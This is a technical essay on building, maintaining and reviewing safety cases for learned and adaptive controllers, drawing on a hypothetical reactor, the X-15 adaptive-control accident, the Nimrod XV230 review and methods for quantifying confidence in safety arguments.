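A human pilot can serve as another backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a learned autopilot in which a conventional recovery function acts first, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot if the recovery function fails. The 737 MAX accidents showed that a safety case can't just assume the pilot will recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds.

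Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project in which a cargo drone flies over unpopulated land and a safety function ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This may destroy the drone, but it protects people on the ground by keeping the drone away from them. Ending the flight this way would be unacceptable with passengers on board, even if the monitor, the software and the failure rates were identical.

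## Keeping the case valid when the controller or its surroundings change

A safety case describes a particular controller, plant and operating staff, and all three will probably change within a few years. The table separates four kinds of change at the reactor because each removes the support for a different part of the case.

| Change | Example | Claims that lapse | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
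| New plant condition, same controller | Deposits build up in the cooling jacket | The plant is within its operating domain, and the simulator matches it | Proofs about how the network responds to its inputs, and test results for the old conditions |
| Planned retraining | The supplier retrains the controller on recent plant data | Every claim about the controller's behaviour, including its demand rate | The hazard list, checks on the simulator, and tests of the shutdown and relief valve, if the new version keeps to the conditions they cover |
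| Continuous adaptation | An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters after every batch | The parameters in service are the ones the team tested | Proofs and tests that cover every setting the controller can reach |
| Change in use | Staff stop watching the temperature display | Assumed demand rates, and any credit for people stepping in | Evidence about the equipment itself |

A lapsed claim may still be true, but the operator no longer has good grounds for it.

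Changes in use are the easiest to miss because nobody touches the equipment. Suppose the reactor's staff used to take over by hand whenever the temperature climbed. After the learned controller behaves well for a year, they pay less attention and take over less often. The shutdown then has to act more often, even though the controller is as good as before.

### How engineers normally manage a change

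The conventional steps for managing a change are configuration control, impact analysis, repeated verification and renewed acceptance. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) has separate clauses on monitoring a system in service and on modifying it. The standard doesn't apply to systems that authorities had already accepted, but it applies to later modifications of those systems as far as is reasonably practicable.

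Configuration control means keeping an exact record of what each plant has installed. For the learned controller, the record should include the trained parameters, the training data, the reward and the version of the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a fleet may run several versions at once while an update spreads. If the ten plants ran different versions, the operator would have to match every hour of operation and every demand to the version running at the time.

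In an impact analysis, engineers start from the item that will change and trace every claim that depends on it. For example, a retrained controller might close the cooling valve faster than the old one did. The temperature could then climb faster in an upset, and the shutdown's trip point might now be too high. The team would have to re-examine the shutdown even though nobody had changed it.

The team then repeats the affected tests. With conventional software, engineers can limit this work by dividing the program into modules and showing that a change to one cannot affect the others. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so engineers usually have no unaffected module to exclude from retesting. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing to make up for the difficulty of tracing changes to requirements.

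Finally, the operator updates the safety case and an assessor decides whether to accept it again. Bloomfield and colleagues advise working out what evidence this will require before making the change, because some of it may be hard to get afterwards. They also advise comparing the risk of updating the controller with the risk of not updating it. If the installed controller mishandles blocked cooling lines, for example, it keeps running with that known fault while the update awaits approval.

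### What monthly retraining does to the evidence

Suppose the supplier retrains the controller every month and installs each new version at all ten plants. Each version then runs for ten plant-months, or 0.83 plant-years. If it causes no demands in that time, the zero-failure bound on its demand rate is 3 ÷ 0.83, or about 3.6 demands per year, at 95% confidence, which is well above the limit of 0.1 that the safety case needs.

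At more than one demand a year, the shutdown is no longer in low-demand mode, so multiplying the demand rate by the PFD no longer gives the rate of unprotected demands. It would give 3.6 × 0.0044, or about 0.016 per year, but the shutdown fails dangerously only about 0.0088 times a year (one in a million per hour × 8,760 hours). If the staff repair it after the first demand it misses, there can't be more unprotected demands than shutdown failures.

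The shutdown's failure rate therefore sets the limit. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100, so the bound on runaways is 0.0088 × 0.01, or about 88 in a million per year, roughly 18 times the target. The true frequency could be much lower, because the controller may be better than we can infer from its short record and because the yearly test will find some shutdown failures before the shutdown is needed. Even this bound is available only at the end of the month, when the supplier is about to replace the version with a new one that has no operating history.

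The operator could retrain less often, but ten plants would have to run each version for three years to gather the required 30 plant-years. The alternative is to justify counting some of the evidence from one version toward the next.

One argument pools the records of all the versions. After three years without a demand, the 36 versions have 30 plant-years between them, which supports a claim that their average rate was below 0.1 per year. This is evidence about the supplier's retraining process. To apply it to the next version, the operator has to assume that the process will keep producing similar controllers, which is doubtful if the supplier changes the simulator or the reward. The average can also be below the limit when one version's rate was far above it. A version that caused 1.2 demands per year, 12 times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of completing its month at ten plants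 without causing one.

The team could instead feed recorded plant data to both versions and compare their commands. If the commands are nearly identical in every recorded state, some of the old version's operating history is relevant to the new one. However, small differences can add up because each command changes the plant's next state. The recorded data also contains few of the dangerous situations in which the controller's response matters most.

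Repeating the simulated tests is more promising. With ten cooling upsets a year, the operator needs 300 successes to support the required limit, and a simulator could probably run those in a day. The earlier checks on the simulator still apply as long as the new version of the controller keeps the reactor within the conditions they cover. The upsets should be new each month, because passing tests the supplier has already seen is weaker evidence.

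Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend a phased roll-out, because the full effect of changing a learned component is hard to predict. Installing each version at one plant first would expose fewer people to a bad one. It would also reduce the first month's operating experience to 0.083 plant-years, so the operator would depend even more on tests.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller changes without anyone installing a new version. The best-documented accident involving one is the loss of an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew.

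The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had commanded, and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain determined how far the surfaces moved for a given difference. The system raised the gain until the surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, an early sign of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. This let it adapt to thinner or denser air without measuring the air.

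The aircraft flew 65 times with this system, and pilots considered it better than the fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain was often wrong. At high altitude it rose to its maximum because the control surfaces had little effect. When the aircraft returned to dense air, the gain should have dropped quickly, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the drop. The same surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no surface movement available for roll. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

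The accident started with a motor-driven probe that engineers had added to one wingtip for an experiment. Nobody considered the probe critical to the flight. According to NASA (2015), it had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers assumed it would be acceptable everywhere. They did not know that its commercial motor contained a high-voltage component, which could produce electrical arcs in thin air.

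*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The data reaching the ground became erratic, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported two malfunction lights. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system. A two-mode attitude display may also have misled him. Ground control told him he was looking "real good" one minute before he reported a spin.

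Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began oscillating, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They think disengaging the adaptive system would probably have prevented it, and that Adams could very likely have recovered the aircraft if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

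In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later examined whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the aircraft with its MH-96 controller and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, although the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller whose proof of stability allows for lost effectiveness and for limits on how far the surfaces can move. With the new controller, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault.

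Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such controllers, every X-15 flight would have been safe. This goes well beyond what they simulated. They chose the 80% loss as a fault that could produce similar behaviour, rather than taking it from accident measurements. The real disturbance also affected the instruments, and proving the controller stable could not have prevented a pilot from misreading his display. Their result is better evidence that the MH-96 adapted badly than that a modern adaptive controller would be safe after an unexpected fault.

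### Freezing, limiting and pre-approving changes

The simplest remedy is to freeze the controller. All its operating history then counts towards the same version, and the team can test the exact parameters that will run the plant. For many plants this is probably worth some loss of performance. Even on the X-15, according to NASA's 1971 report, pilots rated the fixed-gain and adaptive systems about equally except in thin air. But deposits still build up in the reactor's cooling jacket when its controller is frozen, so the operator still has to find out when the plant no longer resembles the one in the tests.

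If adaptation is necessary, the designer can restrict it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining acceptable regions for the parameters and keeping a safety monitor around the controller. On the reactor, this might mean fixing the network and letting the controller adjust only one number, a correction for lost cooling capacity. The team could test the correction across its whole range. The team would also have to limit how fast the correction can change and test the controller during those changes, because a controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting changes quickly.

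Limits alone may not be enough. The X-15's MH-96 controller had a maximum gain, but a gain that suited thin air was far too high in dense air. A useful limit would have had to depend on conditions in the surrounding air, and the designers had chosen an adaptive system partly to avoid measuring those conditions. Similarly, the right limit for the reactor's correction may depend on the feed concentration or the age of the catalyst.

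NASA took a more cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket, adding an adaptive part to a fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. The designers kept the algorithm simple so that they could relate it to established measures of stability. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 aircraft flown to imitate the rocket on more than 100 trajectories. Jeb Orr, who also worked on the X-15 analysis, warned that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the MH-96's oscillation. An older mathematical technique for predicting such oscillations helped the investigators understand it.

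A regulator can also approve some changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on this to makers of medical devices with AI-enabled software. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the first version to December 2024 and the current one to 18 August 2025. A plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker can then carry out the approved modifications without seeking separate authorisation for each significant change, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

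A similar plan for the reactor might allow the supplier to retrain the same network on data from within the operating domain. It would specify the tests each version must pass and when the plant should return to the previous version. A new product, a new sensor or a different reward would fall outside the plan and require a full review.

This would speed up approval, but it would not provide more evidence about any one version. The assessor would in effect be accepting that every version that passes the tests is safe enough. If the tests missed a particular fault, the supplier could install a version with that fault at ten plants without anyone outside the company reviewing it. Pre-approval therefore makes most sense for narrow changes that the tests can check well, with an independent assessor reviewing a random sample of new versions.

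### Detecting drift and unfamiliar conditions

A frozen controller needs a way to detect when the plant has left its operating domain. Range checks can catch feed or cooling water outside the listed limits. Gradual drift is harder to detect because every reading may stay within its limits while the relationship between readings changes. For example, as deposits build up in the jacket, the same flow of cooling water removes less heat. The plant can use the water's flow and temperature rise to estimate the heat removed, and compare this with the simulator's prediction. A widening gap would be a reason to doubt the claim that the simulator matches the plant.

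*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines such conditions into a running estimate of safety for a self-parking car. The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, uses a fault tree to find contributing conditions, such as fog, poor light and a wet road, and sets measurable limits for each condition. A Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, then uses current sensor readings to estimate how well the car's object detector should be working and how uncertain that estimate is.

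They also use simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, and their printed example shows why someone should review the result. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the operating domain in certain conditions. Another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it in the same conditions if there is little rain, so the two rules conflict at 60 km/h on a dry day. In heavier rain, the rules put visibility below about 2,600 metres inside the domain and better visibility outside it, which makes little physical sense. A program may have learned this from a quirk in the simulations, or the printed rules may contain a mistake. An operator who used them without checking could switch off a safe system in good conditions or leave it running in bad ones.

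### Safety performance indicators and dynamic safety cases

Drift checks are one example of a safety performance indicator (SPI). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced the term for a measurement, with a threshold, that is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the operator has reason to think the claim is false. An SPI can be a lagging indicator, which counts failures after they happen, or a leading indicator, which measures something that may change before a failure.

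| Claim or assumption at the reactor | Possible indicator | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The controller causes no more than 0.1 demands per year | Number of shutdown trips | Lagging |
| The controller keeps the temperature well below the trip point | Number of times it comes within 5 degrees | Leading |
| The simulator matches the plant | Gap between predicted and measured temperatures | Leading |
| The plant tests the shutdown on time | Days overdue | Leading |
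| The two temperature sensors are independent and accurate | Difference between their readings | Leading |

Some thresholds follow from the safety case. For example, the shutdown's PFD rises above its limit if the yearly test is routinely more than about seven weeks late, so the alarm should come well before that. Other thresholds, such as the one for near approaches, need judgement, because staff will soon ignore the indicator if its threshold is too low and will get little warning from it if the threshold is too high.

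In a dynamic safety case, software uses such measurements to keep revising the confidence in each claim while the system runs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 proposal by Denney, Pai and Habli. Its method uses subjective logic, which expresses an opinion about a claim as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1.

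They tried it on a simulated car that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before the simulation, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956 that it performs well enough, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty. They then added uncertainty because the test data might be poor. During the simulation, the monitor examined frames in groups of ten and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half the cones in a frame.

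After each group, the software updates the opinion by adding the ten frames to the existing evidence, which reduces the uncertainty. It then penalizes any violations by moving some belief to disbelief. Suppose one of the ten frames is a violation and the opinion still has its original value. Adding the frames alone would lower the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555. If the penalty then removes a share of belief equal to the belief assigned to a violation, here 1/12, the belief falls to about 0.88.

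The method behaved as intended in the simulations. Belief dropped when the detector missed cones, probably because other objects hid them, and recovered slowly afterwards. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced fewer frames.

This shows that the update rule works as designed, but not that the belief values it produces are accurate. Herd and colleagues did not test whether low belief predicted accidents, or whether the method gave a better warning than a simple count of violations. They departed from Bayesian updating to make belief respond faster to violations, so an assessor cannot treat it as the probability that the claim is true. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden in one group may well be hidden in the next. Finally, the simulator supplied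 the position of every cone, whereas a car on a real road would need some other way to detect that it had missed one.

Herd and colleagues suggest that operators could restrict the system when confidence falls, while regulators might prefer periodic summaries to a live stream. They also suggest waiting until a drop persists before acting, to avoid switching back and forth. Waiting is sensible when deciding when to retrain a model, but a controller about to overheat a reactor needs a response within seconds, so the shutdown should never wait for the dynamic safety case.

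### Whether indicators can warn of a rare catastrophe

Indicators work best when one layer of protection gets worse while the others still function. If the reactor's shutdown has a PFD of 0.0044 and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, about 1 demand in 23,000 leads to a runaway. If the controller deteriorated until it caused 1 demand per year at each plant instead of 0.1, the ten plants would have a trip about every five weeks instead of once a year. The operator would almost certainly notice long before a runaway.

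This depends on the layers being independent. If the shutdown and the relief valve share a wrong assumption about the reaction's heat, the plant could run for years with no trips and excellent indicators, then have a runaway at the first severe upset. A controller can also perform perfectly until it meets a combination of conditions that its training did not include. There might be no near approaches before that failure, because nothing would have been getting worse.

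A controller that compensates well can also hide a developing problem. NASA found that X-15 pilots generally did not notice failed electronic components, partly because the adaptive system made up for them. On the reactor, the controller might hold the temperature steady for months by opening the cooling valve a little further each week. The temperature would look ideal until the valve was fully open and could add no more cooling, so the valve's position would be a better early indicator than the temperature.

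People also have to act on the warning. The X-15's two brief losses of roll control had already exposed a weakness that contributed to the accident. On the last flight, ground control had signs of trouble nearly three minutes before Adams reported the spin. NASA reports that after several years of flying, people had come to see the aircraft as operational rather than experimental. The reactor's operator should decide in advance which readings require staff to return to the old controller or stop the feed, and give the shift team authority to take either step without first asking whether production can wait.

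## Reviewing a safety case and judging how far to believe it

Before the reactor's operator can put the learned controller into service, an independent assessor must decide whether to believe the safety case. The people who wrote it want it approved, and they know the plant far better than the assessor does. Reviewers of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, were in much the same position when they approved a safety case that left a fatal fire hazard unresolved.

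### How the Nimrod safety case failed

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a review that reported in October 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how leaking fuel met an exposed hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach.

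Quite possibly nothing on the aircraft had broken. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, explains that fuel most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling and ran back to the hot pipe. The valve and the pipe were working as designed. The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions: fitting the original hot-air pipe in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit fed by that pipe in about 1979, and adding permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

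The safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, successor to the companies that made those decisions, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. According to the review, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished its work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

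Neither of the other organisations found out. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). That is fair about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared. But the review concluded with certainty that the hot-air pipe ignited the fuel, and an open hazard about that pipe needed to be resolved wherever the fuel came from.

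People assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had been flying for 30 years, so the work became an exercise in documenting what they thought they already knew. The flying record did not support that belief. The refuelling equipment had been in place for less than half of that time, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had been flying them harder since the late 1990s. One crew had already had to ditch a Nimrod because of a fire they could not put out. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a duct in the same air-conditioning system ruptured on another Nimrod.

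Financial pressure and reorganisation made careful work less likely. *The Nimrod Review* describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation had set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years, which distracted people from airworthiness. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His conclusion is convincing, even though such judgements are easy to make in hindsight, because the relevant facts were available to anyone who asked the right people.

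### A procedure for reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises Kelly's review method in four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it is drawn correctly, checks that it is complete enough to assess, and then tries to defeat it. The first stage can take most of the time, because a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who struggles to find the argument may comment mainly on the presentation.

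In the procedure below, the reviewer spends most of the effort trying to defeat the argument. *MASSC Issue 3* lists errors in the Nimrod safety case that show what a reviewer can find at each step.

1. Check the scope. The assessor confirms that the documents describe the system that will actually run. The Nimrod's analysts credited the area where the fire started with a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. At the reactor, the assessor should compare the digital fingerprint of the installed parameters with that of the tested ones, then walk round the plant and find the shutdown's valve.

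2. Trace each claim to its evidence. The assessor follows a claim down to the original record and asks whether that record supports it. The Nimrod team wrote that in-service data put the chance of a fuel coupling leaking at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. The reactor's assessor should likewise ask for the raw failure records behind the relief valve's 1 in 100.

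3. Test every assumption. The Nimrod's analysts assumed that the pipe was hot only while the engines were starting. Crews in fact used it throughout the flight to supply the air conditioning, as any of them could have explained. The analysts also relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places. The reactor argument contains the assumption that only controller failures cause demands. The assessor can test this by going through the log of past shutdown trips and looking for other causes, such as a failed pump.

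4. Look for missing hazards. The assessor should write a list of hazards before reading the operator's, because it is hard to think of new ones with a finished list in view. The Nimrod team missed the possibility that fuel from the overflow valve would run along the outside of the aircraft and seep back in, although crews had already seen this happen. At the reactor, the assessor should ask the night shift what has worried them.

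5. Search for counter-evidence. A safety case normally cites the tests that went well. The assessor should ask for the rest: failed runs, abandoned versions of the controller, and every occasion when staff took over by hand. For the Nimrod, the duct rupture of 2004 would have been an obvious find.

6. Decide what would change the verdict. The assessor should write this down before the final results arrive, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad one. If each of ten plants has 0.1 demands per year, the group should expect one a year. The chance of four or more in a year is then less than 2%, so the assessor could accept the controller on condition that all ten plants return to the old one after a fourth trip.

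No assessor has time to do all this for every claim, so they should start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were false. At the reactor, that means the claim that the three protections are independent. Some defects make further reading unnecessary. An assessor who learned that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open could have sent the case back without reading any test reports.

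The manual also gives the example of a squadron that claims all its aircrew are qualified. This sounds right but cannot be true of a training unit, which has to fly with people who are still learning. The accurate claim is that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. This wording prompts the assessor to ask about the instructors, which the original would not have done.

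### Fallacies in published safety arguments

The reasoning in a safety case can be faulty even when the evidence is accurate. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for such faults in three published safety cases. One was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European airspace. The third was for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, where the argument has to hold for ten million years.

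Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they considered faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different fallacies on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The vertical-separation case used four statements to support its claim that there was valid evidence for the design of flight-crew training. Three of them established only that somebody had specified the training, which is not evidence that the training was good. The airspace study argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

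Judging by the totals, both reviewers found only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Part of the gap arose because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring faulty inference, while reviewer B marked it every time. But even if A had marked every instance, they would have agreed on no more than 19 of the 45. Each also found two cases of ambiguous language in the vertical-separation argument, but none were the same. A safety case that has passed one careful reader may therefore contain many problems that a second would catch.

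The study was small, and the reviewers expected from the start to find fallacies. They chose three cases out of eight partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. They examined only the reasoning. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the fallacies they counted don't show that any of the systems was unsafe.

Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general lists of fallacies into one for safety arguments, with 33 entries in eight categories.

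| Category | How it might appear at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The shutdown is reliable because it is SIL 2, and it is SIL 2 because it is reliable |
| Diversionary arguments | Forty pages on the supplier's quality awards surround one paragraph on blocked cooling lines |
| Fallacious appeals | Other plants already use this controller |
| Mathematical fallacies | Twenty successful tests show that the relief valve fails less than 1 time in 100 |
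| Unsupported assertions | There are no other hazards, because nobody has reported any |
| Anecdotal arguments | The controller coped with last summer's warm cooling water, so it can cope with any cooling fault |
| Omission of key evidence | Each protection works, but nobody has examined how they affect each other |
| Linguistic fallacies | "Adequate cooling" means one flow in the hazard analysis and another in the test plan |

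The claim that there are no other hazards is acceptable if somebody has searched hard for them and can describe the search.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks the form of the safety case is itself the problem. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her objections, which people in the field still debate. The main one is that having to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, so she thinks certifiers should concentrate on "attempting to show that it is unsafe" (quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group).

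In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson added that reviewers are prone to the same confirmation bias as authors. Leveson also thought it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to evaluate a new argument for each system, and expected prescriptive rules based on past accidents to work better. In a later message, Leveson argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what to show the regulator.

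Nimrod is excellent evidence for the first part of this, but the evidence for the second part is weaker. A required process still leaves people to decide which hazards are credible and how severe they are. Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS followed FAA guidance and passed certification. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked on the mailing list why, if bias is such a problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. MCAS suggests that it sometimes does and, if so, abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias.

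Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge it, although they reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write a safety case at the end of a project. The SCSC group thinks the usual definitions of a safety case contribute to the bias because they require a convincing argument that the system is safe. To avoid replacing this bias with the opposite one, the group proposes a definition that requires a case for both the "safe" and the "unsafe" characteristics of the system.

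The group also argues that a well-made safety case succeeds even when it fails to show that the system is safe, because it tells people something they needed to know. Few companies would gladly pay for that result, which may be why the definitions barely allow for it.

Haddon-Cave reached a similar position from the Nimrod evidence. The review recommended keeping the method but renaming the documents "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The military's manual still calls them safety cases. The review also recommended giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role in writing them. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

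For the reactor, both sides would probably accept an arrangement in which the operator writes the case and a separate team gets a budget and a few weeks to show that the reactor can run away. This resembles the countercase in Assurance 2.0. It would provide the search for danger that Leveson demands, as well as a written argument that others can check.

To help settle how much the framing matters, researchers could give several teams the same system with known hazards, ask half to argue that it is safe and half that it is unsafe, and count the hazards each half finds. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on a narrower question, whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. A team could structure its argument better without finding more hazards.

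### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates", a statement Wilkinson singles out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is almost worthless as evidence about safety cases. Drilling for oil at sea is more dangerous than most work, and Britain imposed safety cases offshore because of a disaster, so one would expect a high accident rate whether safety cases helped, did nothing or made matters slightly worse.

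The evidence for the benefits of safety cases is not much better. For the benefits that proponents claim, Habli and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, which draws on published work and interviews with practitioners. This is a reasonable way to find out what people in the field believe and why. It cannot establish that safety cases prevent accidents, because practitioners who have spent years on safety cases have reasons to think well of them and rarely see what would have happened without one.

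Habli and colleagues add that nobody has answered the question for most other safety activities either. This is a fair reply to anyone who would replace safety cases with something equally untested, but it gives no reason to think that safety cases work.

Directly testing whether safety cases reduce accidents would be nearly impossible. Suppose an oil platform without a safety case has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a safety case halves that rate. If researchers compared 100 platforms with safety cases to 100 without, they would see about three major accidents every 20 years across both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 70 accidents, which would take more than four centuries.

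Before-and-after comparisons are quicker but hard to interpret. An industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually also gets new rules and a stronger regulator, and its managers become more afraid of accidents. If accidents then become rarer, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers would learn more by counting more common events, such as gas leaks, or by comparing how many serious hazards teams find with and without a safety case.

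Inge, Gardner and Brooking, in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, report that people often write long safety case reports for minor, very low-hazard equipment, while investigators of accidents to complex systems keep finding problems that the safety case had overlooked. They suggest using one shared argument for whole groups of simple items, which would leave more time for the dangerous ones. Inge and Gardner work for the British defence procurement organisation, so they are criticising a system they work within. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the worst outcome as a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and spend little time making the plant safe.

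The argument that safety cases work currently rests mostly on plausibility. Someone who has to write down why a plant is safe may notice that they don't know, and a written argument gives others specific claims to challenge. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" after documenting one of the worst examples. A good safety case should give the reactor's assessor some reassurance, but the assessor should not lower the plant's estimated accident rate merely because it has one.

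### Putting a number on confidence

After these checks, the assessor will believe some claims more firmly than others. Several groups have tried to express such judgements as numbers and use them to calculate how far to believe the top claim. Three methods are common.

A Bayesian network assigns each claim a probability and specifies how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total of 1 between "true", "false" and "could be either", so an assessor can express ignorance without assigning even odds. Subjective logic, which some dynamic safety cases use, combines belief, disbelief and uncertainty with a base rate, the probability the assessor would use without any evidence. The base rate determines how to divide the uncertainty between true and false.

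A small example shows how they work. The claim is that the plant's technicians calibrate the temperature sensors properly. An auditor checks eight calibration records and finds all eight in order. In the standard formula for subjective logic, which Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, set out, r good results and s bad ones give:

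> belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
>
> disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
>
> uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Here belief is 8/10, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/10. With a base rate of one half, the assessor adds half the uncertainty to the belief and gets a probability of 90%.

The other two methods can also start from a confidence of 0.9. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the assessor assigns 0.8 to "true" and 0.2 to "could be either", then splits the 0.2 equally between true and false. In the Bayesian network, the assessor starts with even odds and judges that a good report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A second auditor then checks eight different records and also finds them all in order.

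| Method | How it combines the reports | After one report | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective logic | Pools the 16 records, so belief is 16/18 | 90% | 94.4% |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Multiplies the undecided shares, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 90% | 98% |
| Bayesian network | Multiplies the odds, 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 | 90% | 98.8% |

From the same audit findings, one method leaves 5.6% doubt and another leaves 1.2%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results differ because this version of subjective logic treats the records as a sample and estimates what share of calibrations are good, while the other two methods treat each auditor as a witness to a single fact. An assessor who picked a method without noticing this could be more than four times as doubtful as a colleague, for reasons unrelated to the plant.

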